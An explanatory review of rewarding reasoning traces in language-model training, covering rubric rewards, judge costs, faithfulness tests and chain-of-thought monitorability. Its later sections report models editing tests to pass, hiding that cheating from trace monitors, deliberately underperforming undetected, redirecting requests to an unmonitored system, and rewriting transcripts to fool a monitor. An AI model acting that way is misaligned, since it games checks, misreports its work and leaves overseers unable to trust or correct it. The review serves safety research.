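A rubric can also improve the soundness of the reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared a model rewarded according to a rubric for its mathematical reasoning with one rewarded only for correct answers. The rubric-trained model was more likely to find a correct answer within a given number of attempts. Its lead grew when attempts also needed sound reasoning, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the other model more often reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. A manual check found no sign that Gemini favored the rubric-trained model's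 outputs, so this is some of the better evidence for scoring reasoning directly.

### Keeping responses useful without a judge

A developer may be able to get some of a judge's benefits from a model already in the training setup. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) introduced one such method, CALIF, in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. They wanted models to give useful answers while obeying constraints that a program can check.

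One prompt asked a model to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times. A model trained only on the constraint check replied with the single word "config", which satisfied the constraint but did not explain the function.

CALIF estimates whether a response is a natural reply to the request. Before training, the starting model writes one response to the full prompt and another to the request without its constraints. A frozen copy of the model then scores each response by its average log-probability per token, given only the request. Averaging per token makes responses of different lengths comparable. The scores of the constrained response (ℓ₀) and the unconstrained response (ℓ₁) normally mark the bottom and top of an acceptable range.

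During training, the reward depends on the new response's score ℓ and on *v*, the share of constraints it satisfies:

- If ℓ is below ℓ₀, the reward is *v*.
- If ℓ is between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁, the reward is *v* + 0.1, provided that *v* is above 0.
- If ℓ is above ℓ₁, the reward is 0.

Suppose the range runs from −1.6 to −1.0. A useful response that meets every constraint and scores −1.3 earns 1.1. A one-word response such as "config" is an improbable reply to a request for an explanation, so it might score −5 and earn 1. A response that repeats the same phrase is very predictable, so it might score −0.6 and earn nothing.

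The upper limit is essential. When Yoon and colleagues instead gave a small model a larger bonus for more probable text, its responses became repetitive and grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens. Their average quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91 out of 10.

CALIF still worked when the researchers varied the bonus from 0.001 to 1, perhaps because GRPO's normalization magnifies small differences within a group.

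Across five model configurations, training on the constraint check alone raised the share of responses that met their constraints from 27.0% to 44.9%, but lowered average quality from 4.51 to 2.96. CALIF raised that share to only 34.6%, but average quality was 4.59.

Yoon and colleagues also compared CALIF with two LLM judges, the starting model and the stronger Qwen3-30B-A3B. CALIF beat both on 10 of 11 measures with an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, and on 7 of 11 with Qwen3-4B in its reasoning mode. The stronger judge led to higher response quality than CALIF with both models, by 5.43 to 5.23 for Tülu 3 and 5.32 to 4.95 for Qwen3-4B. This is unsurprising because the researchers gave that judge the same instructions they used to measure quality.

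CALIF scores only the final answer, not the reasoning trace that Qwen3-4B wrote before it. The results are a good reason to consider this kind of reward for explanations, but they don't show that it makes traces easier to follow.

### The price of a million scores

The cost of a judge depends mainly on how many rollouts it reads. A run with 1,000 steps, 128 prompts per step and 8 rollouts per prompt needs

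1,000 × 128 × 8 = 1,024,000 judge calls

If each call includes 4,000 tokens of instructions, problem and trace, the judge reads about 4.1 billion tokens. This costs $4,096 for every dollar the provider charges per million input tokens. If the judge also writes a 200-token explanation of each score, it produces about 205 million output tokens, which usually cost more than input tokens.

Calls also take time. If each one takes 2 seconds and the developer can run 64 at once, the 1,024 calls in one training step take 32 seconds. This adds almost 9 hours to the whole run unless the developer overlaps the calls with other work.

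An encoder needs much less compute, partly because it is smaller and partly because it processes fewer tokens. As a rule of thumb, a language model performs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token it processes. The table uses this rule to compare scorers. GPT-OSS-120B has about 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion of them for each token.

| Scorer | Text read per rollout | Trillion operations per rollout |
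|---|---|---|
| Format or length check | Whole rollout | Close to 0 |
| Encoder with 0.6 billion parameters | 500 tokens | 0.6 |
| CALIF with an 8-billion-parameter model | 500 tokens | 8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B as a judge | 4,000 tokens | 41 |
| Judge using all of its 72 billion parameters | 4,000 tokens | 576 |

By this estimate, the encoder does about 68 times less computation than GPT-OSS-120B and 960 times less than the larger judge. This fits Pappone and colleagues' statement that an encoder is orders of magnitude cheaper. But if the encoder also had to read 4,000 tokens, it would do only about 8.5 times less computation than GPT-OSS-120B.

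*Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports training times with and without a GPT-OSS-120B judge. Ordinary GRPO took 8.8 hours on four GPUs. Training with the judge took 11.7 hours on five, one of which ran only the judge. The paper describes this as a 33% increase in time. Counting the extra GPU, the total rose 66%, from 35.2 to 58.5 GPU-hours.

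A reward can also slow training by changing what the model writes. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the reward model that favored long responses added 10 hours to training, largely because the model being trained had to generate much more text.

### Paying for references

Embedding and keyword rewards take little compute, but they need a reference to compare the text with. The developer pays for each reference only once, however many rollouts are compared with it. If a stronger model wrote a 1,000-token reference for each of 10,000 questions, the 10 million output tokens would cost $100 at $10 per million.

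Human-written references can cost more than the judge they replace. If a tutor earns $30 an hour and takes ten minutes per explanation, each one costs $5, or $50,000 for 10,000. At $1 per million input tokens, running the judge from the earlier example on every rollout would cost about $4,100. Pappone and colleagues' method was cheap partly because their exam questions already came with tutors' explanations.

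LLM judges can also require preparation. A general rubric for clear reasoning works for any problem, but writing a separate rubric for each question may take as much effort as writing a reference.

### Judging fewer rollouts

With a gated reward, a developer can save money by calling the judge only on correct answers, since wrong answers get no auxiliary reward. If half the answers are correct, this halves the number of judge calls.

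Zhou and colleagues instead skipped whole groups of rollouts. They trained a model to classify long texts and explain its decisions, using a judge to check whether each claim in the reasoning trace came from the input text. With 16 prompts per step, 8 rollouts per prompt and 260 steps, judging every rollout would have taken 33,280 calls. They halved that number by filtering out groups whose answers were all right or all wrong before calling the judge. The same saving would reduce the million-call example to 512,000 calls and about 2 billion input tokens.

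The filter reduces the number of judge calls, but the model still has to generate the rollouts that the filter discards. Zhou and colleagues sampled extra prompts so that enough useful groups would remain.

In their case, the judge added little. A different language model's ratings of explanation quality rose from 3.44 to 3.72 out of 5 for predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, but only from 4.31 to 4.33 for predicting hospital readmissions. Classification performance didn't clearly improve on either task, so they left the judge out of their standard method.

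### The rewards side by side

The table lists the cost of scoring separately from the material a developer must prepare. Researchers have observed each hack in training unless it is marked as possible.

| Reward | Input needed | Cost of scoring | Typical hack | Best-supported benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Correct answer or tests | Very low | Reaching the right answer through flawed reasoning | Higher accuracy |
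| Format | Rules for tags or language | Very low | Producing the tags without solving the problem | Separates trace from answer and limits language mixing |
| Length | Token count and a target or limit | Very low | Skipping steps under a penalty, padding under a bonus | A mild penalty shortens traces, often with little loss of accuracy |
| Keyword or word overlap | Reference text or list of concepts | Very low | Stuffing in expected words | Ordered keyword matching improves open-ended responses |
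| Embedding | Reference text and an encoder | One short pass per rollout | Writing on the right topic with the wrong logic (possible) | Explanations that language models prefer |
| Matching or checking steps | Worked solution or logic solver | Usually low | Repeating correct steps (possible) | Higher accuracy in small models |
| Probability range (CALIF) | Frozen starting model and two sample responses per prompt | One extra pass per rollout | Repetition, if there is no upper limit | Meets more constraints without making answers less useful |
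| LLM judge | Instructions, sometimes with a reference or rubric for each question | One model call per rollout | Writing phrases that fool the judge, or writing at length | Fewer correct answers reached through flawed reasoning |

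## Does more readable reasoning become more faithful?

Making reasoning more readable does not reliably make it more faithful. Most experiments on format, keyword and judge rewards did not measure faithfulness. Where researchers have measured it separately, readable text has been a poor guide to what influenced the model's answer. Faithfulness seems to depend more on whether the model needs to write out its reasoning to reach its answer.

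### Planting hints and changing steps

In a hint test, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B. They keep the cases where the hint changed the model's answer and check whether the reasoning trace mentions the hint. If a hint makes a model switch to B on 50 questions, and 15 of those traces mention the hint, the admission rate is 30%.

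*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle et al., 2026) describes two earlier studies, by Turpin et al. (2023) and by Chen et al. at Anthropic (2025), in which language models frequently based their answers on hints that their reasoning traces never mentioned.

Newer results are more encouraging. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations, some of which change the prompt and test whether a monitor can find evidence of the change in the reasoning trace. Most leading reasoning models did fairly well. During two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little, much as Xiong and colleagues found in small models. The main exception was a test of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, where the traces helped monitors very little.

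In the other common test, researchers cut the trace short, delete a step or change a number, then check whether the answer changes. Yu and colleagues' causal importance measure is one such test. If a trace says "12 × 7 = 84" and the model still answers 84 after researchers change the line to "12 × 7 = 94", the model probably didn't rely on that line. But it may have relied on the line and recovered the right number from elsewhere in the trace, so an unchanged answer is not conclusive.

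### How much does one step matter?

Both tests usually evaluate a whole response. Du and colleagues wanted to evaluate each step, so they applied the idea of advantage, which GRPO computes for a whole rollout, to single steps of a trace.

The model continues its own trace 50 times from just before a step, and the researchers count how many continuations reach the answer it originally gave. They then do the same from just after the step:

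advantage = share reaching the original answer from after the step − share from before it

In one geometry problem, the model's reasoning included two similar-looking remarks about a possible error. The first, about the problem setup, had no effect. The second came much later, concerned the coordinates of point A, and led the model to find a sign error. The share of continuations reaching the right answer rose from about 52% to about 94%, giving that step an advantage of 0.42.

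When the true share is one half, an estimate from fifty continuations has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 0.07, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 0.10. Relying on a single comparison would therefore miss many real effects and produce some false positives. Du and colleagues instead looked for lasting shifts in the share. They called a step consequential if there was at least a 95% probability that the shift exceeded 0.1.

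Only 1.8% of the steps that Qwen3-1.7B wrote on maths problems with its thinking mode off qualified, and the share was even smaller with it on. In correct responses, steps that dealt with uncertainty were among the most likely to be consequential. A reward like TRACE, which gives hedged claims lower marks, could discourage such steps. In incorrect responses, the step most likely to be consequential was the one stating the final answer, which suggests that the model may often have made the answer up at the end.

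The researchers also combined their measure with a hint test. They gave Qwen3-1.7B, in thinking mode, 100 accounts of people's behaviour and asked whether the author was in the wrong. Most readers had thought so. The model sided with the author 37% of the time without a cue, and 95% of the time with a cue suggesting that the author was not in the wrong.

The cue also made the reasoning less likely to affect the answer. Without the cue, 58% of traces had at least one consequential step, compared with 15% when it was present. In the remaining traces, no step made a real difference to the answer, including any step that mentioned the cue. A model can therefore pass a hint test by acknowledging the hint in a trace that had no real effect on its answer.

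But a step with zero advantage isn't necessarily useless. Suppose a strong model always evaluates a long logical expression correctly, from any starting point. The step that works out one of the brackets has zero advantage because the model would have worked it out anyway, yet the solution may depend on it. The measure finds the steps where the outcome was still uncertain, which are only part of what a faithful trace should show.

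### Can a judge find the steps that mattered?

If readable text showed how the model reached its answer, a careful reader should be able to identify the steps that mattered. Du and colleagues tested this using four Qwen models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters as judges. Each judge read a response and rated the advantage of its steps from −1 to 1.

The larger judges beat chance but did badly. The researchers scored each judge on how close to the top it ranked the rare consequential steps. Even a perfect judge could not score 1 because the correct labels are estimates, so the researchers also calculated the highest achievable score. The best judge reached about a ninth of that score on held-out problems from the main datasets and a sixth on problems from a separate competition set.

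They then fine-tuned the same four models as critics, using measured results from other responses. The table gives the range across critics and both sets of problems.

| | Incorrect responses | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking score, chance | about 0.02 | about 0.02 |
| Ranking score, trained critics | 0.18 to 0.32 | 0.065 to 0.10 |
| Ranking score, ceiling | about 0.6 | 0.51 to 0.64 |
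| Share of the critics' top 0.5% of steps that were consequential | 55% to 72% | 8% to 29% |

The top 0.5% of steps is five in every 1,000. About three of a critic's five picks were consequential in incorrect responses, compared with usually one or none in correct responses.

Du and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. In incorrect responses, the decisive step is often the one that states the final answer, and a critic can flag that step without having learned anything else. Obvious mistakes may also be easier to recognize than the idea that makes a solution work. A critic with 1.7 billion parameters did about as well as one with 27 billion on the main datasets, which suggests that the information is mostly missing from the text.

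The responses came from small models solving maths problems, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere, but they still pose a problem for judge rewards. A judge can check whether a step follows from the one before it and whether a reader could follow both, but it can't determine from the text whether the model relied on either. Rewarding convincing steps may therefore make the steps more convincing without changing the process behind them.

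Gating may make this worse, because the judge's score then counts only for correct responses, where the text reveals least about which steps mattered.

### What people find clear and what helps models

One might still hope that clear reasoning is also the most useful reasoning for a model, so that training for one would bring the other. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, found something closer to the opposite. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to answer questions about which events overlapped in time. Each model learned from one of four kinds of trace, always paired with correct answers:

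- DeepSeek-R1's own traces
- summaries of those traces, which GPT-4o-mini wrote in under 100 words
- explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote after seeing the trace and answer
- short traces that a program built from the relevant facts, so that every step was correct

The researchers also recruited 100 people online. Each person saw five examples of one kind of trace and rated them.

| Trace | Could follow each step (out of 5) | Mental demand (lower is easier) | Accuracy of models trained on it |
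|---|---|---|---|
| R1's own | 3.46 | 4.65 | Highest for three of the four models |
| Summary | 4.54 | 2.87 | Usually in between |
| Explanation | 4.28 | 2.92 | Usually in between |
| Built by a program | 4.84 | 2.31 | Among the lowest |

People found R1's traces the hardest to follow, but most of the models learned more from them than from any other traces. The models learned least from the traces that people found easiest to follow.

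R1's traces were also long, so they may have helped by giving the models more text to learn from. The models were fine-tuned on ready-made text, so the result doesn't show what a readability reward would do in reinforcement learning. The participants also rated "faithfulness", by which the researchers meant agreement with the facts in the question. Nobody tested whether the trained models relied on their traces.

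Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should let the trace serve the model and give users a separate explanation. Users would then not have to read R1's traces, but an explanation written for clarity may be even less faithful to what led to the answer.

### Why need matters

According to OpenAI, one reason to expect traces to be at all informative is that reinforcement learning in effect searches for text that helps the model reach a high-scoring answer. If the model can't solve a problem without writing out a calculation, the trace has to contain that calculation in a usable form. But when the model can solve the problem without writing anything, as with many of Yu and colleagues' puzzles, a trace that reflects how it reached the answer gets no more reward than one that doesn't.

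OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains an extreme example of this. A tester asked which official had the nickname "masked man on the white horse" and told the model to think about anything else in its trace. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk, a ceramic mug and dust in the air, then gave the correct answer. The trace is in flawless English, so a judge that scored only legibility could give it full marks. But it has nothing to do with the answer, which the model could recall without written reasoning.

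On a physics problem, a tester told Astra to alternate capital and small letters throughout its reasoning trace. The model did so, but the trace still contained equations that a patient reader could check. Astra seems to have needed the calculation even though it could change how its reasoning looked.

Researchers call this ability to follow instructions about the trace "controllability" and treat it as a warning sign. It was reassuringly low in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported tests of 13 reasoning models, using instructions such as avoiding certain keywords or writing only in lowercase. No model complied more than 15.4% of the time. The traces often included statements that the model was breaking the rule, but the violations continued.

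Astra, released that September, followed the instruction in 60.9% of traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI compared traces of similar length because long ones are harder to control.

Astra can also solve harder problems than Sol without a trace. The UK AI Security Institute tested both models on maths problems without letting them write any reasoning, and measured difficulty by how long the problems take humans. Astra could solve problems that take 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. Even a much smaller increase would matter, because a trace can omit any reasoning the model can do without it.

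OpenAI followed this up in November 2026 with a study of how each stage of a model's development affects these two abilities. Pachocki and colleagues found that models reason better without a trace when the base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately, and that some changes to the architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. The researchers call both abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but expect traces to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

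The finding about reinforcement learning seems to conflict with the March results, in which a small open model's controllability fell more than tenfold during training on maths. In those tests, controllability also fell when models reasoned for longer, so longer traces may explain some of the drop. It isn't clear why later training had the opposite effect.

The link with perplexity is harder to avoid, because developers want better base models for other reasons. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that models built on better base models can do more without a reasoning trace, and asks all the leading companies to publish this relationship for their own models.

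A reward for readable traces probably didn't cause Astra's decline, because OpenAI restated in March its commitment not to apply optimization pressure directly to the traces of its frontier models. Such a reward probably wouldn't reverse the decline either, since training a model to write more clearly doesn't make it rely on its trace to reach an answer.

### When the model knows that someone is reading

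OpenAI's tests of Astra also show that the model can leave things out of its reasoning traces when it has a reason to. In one test, testers told the model to attack a decoy storage system, and a monitor that read only the traces caught every successful attack. When the testers also told the model that such a monitor was watching, without asking it to evade the monitor, the monitor caught substantially fewer. Astra mostly evaded it by writing less, and some successful attacks came with no trace at all.

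In another test, testers told Astra and Sol to underperform on multiple-choice questions, and both deliberately gave wrong answers. When the testers also told them to avoid detection, a monitor reading the traces caught nearly all of Sol's cases but fewer than 11% of Astra's. Picking a wrong option takes little written reasoning, so traces are likely to be least dependable on this kind of task.

On impossible coding tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating, Astra's traces became less revealing when testers asked it to reveal less, but asking it to reveal more had no effect. Training differs from prompting, so rewarding openness might still work.

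### An incomplete trace can still help an observer

Reasoning traces still have some value. Korbak and colleagues accept that monitoring traces lets some misbehaviour go unnoticed, but still recommend it alongside other safety methods. A trace is useful if a monitor predicts better with it than without it, even if the trace leaves out part of how the model reached its answer.

In almost every setting that OpenAI studied in 2025, monitors that read the reasoning trace did substantially better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final output. Giving a monitor more time to think also helped more when it could see the trace.

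A reasoning trace is usually better evidence of what influenced a response than of what didn't. Suppose a hint influences 500 of 1,000 responses, and the traces mention it in 30% of those 500 and in none of the others. All 150 traces that mention the hint come from influenced responses, so a monitor can act on them. But the hint also influenced 350 of the other 850 responses, or 41%. A missing mention therefore lowers the probability of influence only from 50% to 41%, which is too little for a monitor to rely on.

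When a task requires written reasoning, a trace that doesn't mention it is stronger evidence that the model didn't do it. OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve a hard maths problem while doing a software task, and to hide the answer in its code. The problems normally took Astra 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Astra could solve them, but a monitor with access to both its trace and its actions always noticed. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably can't disguise complex reasoning as ordinary text, so its ability to evade monitors may be largely limited to tasks it can do without written reasoning.

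That conclusion may be a little generous. The monitor was looking for irrelevant maths, which is easy to spot in a software task. A model may also need to write things down, but nothing suspicious. A saboteur could use the trace to keep track of file names and settings without ever stating the purpose. In one of OpenAI's sabotage tests, Astra redirected requests to an unmonitored system and described the change as a permitted test. A monitor that saw both the trace and the actions let it pass.

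Developers can also learn more about a model's reasoning afterward by asking follow-up questions. OpenAI asked models questions such as whether they had used a hint in a meaningful way, and gave the monitor the reasoning they wrote before replying. This made several of its models easier to monitor, especially when they had reasoned only briefly the first time. Showing the monitor only the replies helped less, because the models disclosed more in their reasoning.

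## Can rewarding good-looking reasoning hide bad behaviour?

Rewarding reasoning for looking good can hide bad behaviour. If a reward penalises traces that mention cheating, a model can raise its score either by not cheating or by not mentioning it. In training runs at OpenAI and Google, models learned to cheat more often without saying so. A reward that scores only clarity could cause a weaker version of the same problem, but there is much less evidence for this.

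### Why silence earns reward

Suppose a developer trains a model to repair software and gives it a reward of 1 when the code passes its tests. The model sometimes cheats by changing the tests instead of fixing the code, so the developer adds a monitor that reads only the reasoning trace and cancels the reward if the trace mentions cheating.

| Rollout | Behaviour | Trace mentions cheating | Reward and advantage without monitor | Reward and advantage with monitor |
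|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fixes the code | No | 1 (+0.58) | 1 (+1) |
| B | Cheats | Yes | 1 (+0.58) | 0 (−1) |
| C | Cheats | No | 1 (+0.58) | 1 (+1) |
| D | Tries to fix the code but fails | No | 0 (−1.73) | 0 (−1) |

The monitor makes open cheating less likely, as the developer intended. But it strengthens the training signal equally for the honest fix and the silent cheat, because it can't tell them apart.

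The result is worse on tasks that the model can't yet solve honestly. A group might then contain three rollouts like B and one like C. Without the monitor, all four earn 1 and the group has no effect on training. With the monitor, the silent cheat gets an advantage of +1.73 and each open one gets −0.58, so this group only trains the model to hide its cheating.

A model can hide its cheating only if it can cheat without writing about it. According to Korbak and colleagues, a model might write down a plan to misbehave because it needs the text as working memory or because it tends to think out loud. A penalty can remove the tendency to think out loud with little loss of ability, but removing text that the model needs should also make the misbehaviour harder to carry out.

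### OpenAI's coding experiment

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, March 2025) gave the first clear demonstration of this effect. The team first measured how much traces help in catching cheating. During training, one of OpenAI's most advanced models had discovered two ways to pass coding tests without doing the work. A monitor based on the weaker GPT-4o caught 60% of these cases when it saw only the model's actions and outputs, and 95% when it also saw the traces. Precision was similar, at 81% and 77% respectively.

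They then trained a less advanced model on similar tasks, in which it had to make a small codebase pass its tests. They told the model not to edit the tests but did not prevent it from doing so. A program could identify cheating by undoing any edits to the tests and running them again. If the code had passed before and now failed, the model had cheated.

When the reward depended only on test results, the model cheated more and more, but it openly described the cheating in its traces. About halfway through training, a GPT-4o monitor that read only the traces caught almost all the cheating.

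Baker and colleagues next gave a reward only if the code passed its tests and the trace didn't trigger the monitor. The model solved more tasks honestly and cheated less. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the share of cheating that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero. In a typical trace, the model considered several sensible repairs and listed files to check, then changed a test so that it would always pass. The trace read like ordinary planning, so a legibility score probably wouldn't have revealed the cheating. Anwar and colleagues gave a length bonus to a coding model that had likewise learned to hide its cheating after being trained against a monitor.

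Baker and colleagues compared training with the monitor to using a filter that doesn't change the reward. The filter discards flagged solutions after training and lets the model try again, up to 32 times. Early in training, the model trained with the monitor gave more honest solutions than the ordinary model with the filter, and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through, cheating by the model trained with the monitor began to rise quickly, while the cheating that the filter missed stayed low. Midway through training, however, the ordinary model often failed to produce any acceptable solution in 32 tries.

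A developer could in theory stop training just before the model starts hiding its cheating. Baker and colleagues could identify that moment only because they designed tasks in which a program could detect the cheating. On most real tasks, the developer would see fewer flagged traces and might reasonably think the model had stopped cheating.

The experiment used a simple form of cheating that took little reasoning, and a monitor that also saw the model's actions would have been much more likely to notice it. More complex cheating may be harder to do without writing out the reasoning. Baker and colleagues expect this protection to weaken as models become able to do more without written reasoning, which is what the tests of Astra later found.

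A different kind of test suggests that repeated feedback is a large part of the danger. Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in 2026, to rewrite transcripts of cheating so that the company's training monitor would be less likely to flag them. After one rewrite, the monitor still caught every type of cheating often enough to raise a severe alert. When the model had up to ten rounds of attempts and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the types fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers the repeated test unrealistically hard on its monitor because the company doesn't train its models against the monitor's verdicts. A developer who did train against a monitor would give the model feedback over many thousands of attempts.

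### Google's training run

Google published similar evidence in October 2026. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates the effect of training on traces by analysing an existing small training run that was not part of any production model.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
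| Hacking-related words | Down 61% |
| Share of hacks that the model did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The first two changes are relative to the starting level. A developer who tracked only the words would have concluded that the model was cheating much less, even though its solutions suggested it was cheating more.

If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Silent hacks would then have risen from about 11 to 46, and openly mentioned ones would have fallen from 89 to 80. On this rough estimate, the model cheated openly only slightly less, and most of the change was additional silent cheating.

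In a comparable run without access to the traces, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that pressure on the traces caused the drop in mentions. The comparison doesn't show that the pressure increased cheating, which also rose in Baker and colleagues' ordinary training run.

The effect was also weaker than in the OpenAI experiment. At the end of Google's run, nearly two-thirds of the hacks were still visible in the reasoning, so a monitor would have caught many of them.

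### Does a reward for clarity carry the same risk?

There is no obvious reason why rewarding only legibility would discourage a model from admitting bad behaviour in its reasoning. "The real fix is hard, so I will change the test" is easy to follow, so a judge that scored only legibility should give it the top score.

Such a reward could even help a monitor that fails because it can't understand the trace, but the reward can't restore information the model left out.

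The risk comes from judges that score more than clarity. A developer might ask a judge to score "good reasoning", and the judge may then give a low score to a plan to cheat, which is bad reasoning by most standards. Even a judge with a narrower rubric may give a lower score to a trace with objectionable content, just as neat headings influenced o3-mini's choice between two sets of adverts.

A slightly lower judge score for admitting to cheating would be enough to discourage the admission, because ordinary GRPO magnifies small differences in the judge's scores when every rollout passes the tests. If only one trace in a group contains an admission, and it scores 0.8 while the others score 0.9, training strongly discourages the admission.

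This argument is an inference, because the OpenAI experiment penalized signs of cheating directly, which is a much stronger pressure than a preference for clear prose. Korbak and colleagues' warning about rewarding a trace's length or style cites the same experiment. A direct test would replace the cheating monitor in that experiment with a clarity judge and count the hacks missing from the traces. It could also compare a narrow legibility rubric with a general one, since the danger seems to depend mostly on how broad the rubric is.

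### Pressure without a score

Developers can also put pressure on reasoning traces without scoring them. OpenAI used its monitor to find flaws in training tasks and then fixed them, and Baker and colleagues describe how this could create such pressure. If the monitor catches only cheating that the model mentions in its trace, developers will leave the flaws that allow other cheating unfixed. Later training could then gradually reinforce cheating that the model doesn't mention. Baker and colleagues had not seen this happen, and they expect the pressure to be very small.

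User ratings could have a similar effect. If users see a summary of the trace before choosing between two responses, the summary may affect their choice, and training on those choices would then influence the trace.

Training on the final answer can also change the reasoning trace, because the same network writes both. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, suggests that this effect matters more than accidental grading. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, guesses that Claude models write down significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do. He thinks the main cause is that Claude doesn't separate thinking from answering very sharply, so rewarding good answers also changes how it thinks.

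Models can also inherit habits from older models. Anthropic fine-tuned Mythos Preview on transcripts from earlier models, which had learned from even earlier ones. The oldest had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their traces. This partly confirms the forum account of where Claude's clear traces came from, and is another reason not to assume that clear traces are candid.

### What developers say they do

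OpenAI and Anthropic both say that they try to keep traces out of the reward, and both have found that they didn't always succeed.

In April 2026, Anthropic stated that it does not train its models against monitors that read their traces or internal activations, with two exceptions. It had used filters with access to traces to select some fine-tuning data from earlier models, and a technical error had exposed traces to the reward code in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected only office tasks, tasks that involve using a computer through its graphical interface, and some problems in science, technology and mathematics. The reward code sometimes included preference models, so the reward could have depended on the general quality of the trace. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

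Anthropic doesn't know how much this changed the models' reasoning. In one somewhat reassuring test, researchers replaced Mythos Preview's traces with paraphrases and its performance on maths problems didn't suffer, so the model apparently wasn't using a hidden code there. But the test is little help in detecting omissions, because a paraphrase leaves out whatever the original left out.

Redwood Research lists two earlier cases. A separate error had exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's traces, and Claude Opus 4's traces could be graded because Anthropic hadn't clearly decided whether to avoid doing so. Redwood argues that auditing 100 random reward inputs would probably have caught the 8% error. If the samples were independent, the chance of missing it would be 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. The smaller Opus 4.6 error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so the same audit would miss it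 at least 99% of the time. For rare errors, Redwood suggests an automated test that changes only the trace and checks whether the reward changes.

The problem continued in later models. Anthropic found leaks of this kind in at least 2.7% of episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the investment platform Webull. Anthropic disclosed this in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. It says that new controls should bring the figure below 0.1%.

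In its critique of Anthropic, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding such mistakes. OpenAI later reported that a new automated system had found some in its own training. Graders had read reasoning traces during part of the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, despite OpenAI's policy against grading them. The problem did not affect GPT-5.5.

OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with that analysis, which relies mainly on two findings: seeing the trace had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' results on OpenAI's monitorability tests stayed fairly constant during the affected training. Redwood estimates that this analysis removes about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing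 the models.

These tests could still miss rare statements. Graders with access to traces scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's rollouts. Redwood imagines that in 0.1% of those, the model mentioned a goal of gaining power and received a lower reward for it. That would be 1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015% of all rollouts, or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, which seems to be a mistake.) Because the training run was so large, even this could teach the model to stop mentioning the goal, while its traces on ordinary monitorability tests stayed the same.

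Redwood thinks there is perhaps a 3% chance that the training suppressed mentions of goals the model shouldn't have, or of other worrying things. Even if it did, a monitor would probably still detect a harmful action that required reasoning. The greater loss would be that researchers could miss early evidence of such goals.

OpenAI also tested how much grading it takes to change a trace. All but one of the experiments used more affected samples than any of the released models had, and the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the traces sounded, did not change substantially. Redwood finds this convincing for those properties, but notes that a model might learn to omit rare admissions faster than it learns to sound confident.

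Google's disclosure differs in that it measures the effect of training on traces in a run outside production. Cheng also points out that Gemini models tend to be better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their traces. Pressure on traces might contribute to this, but the companies' models differ in many other ways.

### Should developers reward traces at all?

Many safety researchers think developers should keep all reward off the trace. Baker and colleagues recommend this particularly when optimization pressure is strong. They accept a possible "monitorability tax", meaning that a developer might have to release a slightly weaker model or pay more to run it. If the aim is only to give users something pleasant to read, a developer can easily have a separate model summarize the trace and leave the original untouched.

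This advice goes against an older view among researchers, who generally thought it safer to reward good reasoning steps than to reward only results, because a model rewarded only for results can reach them by bad methods. The research organisation Ought described supervising the process as "safety by construction". Baker and colleagues don't reject that view entirely, but their experiment shows that a model can satisfy the supervisor of its reasoning and still use a bad method.

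In a 2025 position paper, Korbak and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations say a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability if supervising the reasoning made a model much safer. They ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and use them in decisions about training and release. If monitorability falls during training, for example, the developer could go back to an earlier version of the model. The paper makes no recommendation about showing traces to users, because users could report problems but their access would also pressure the developer to make the traces look safe.

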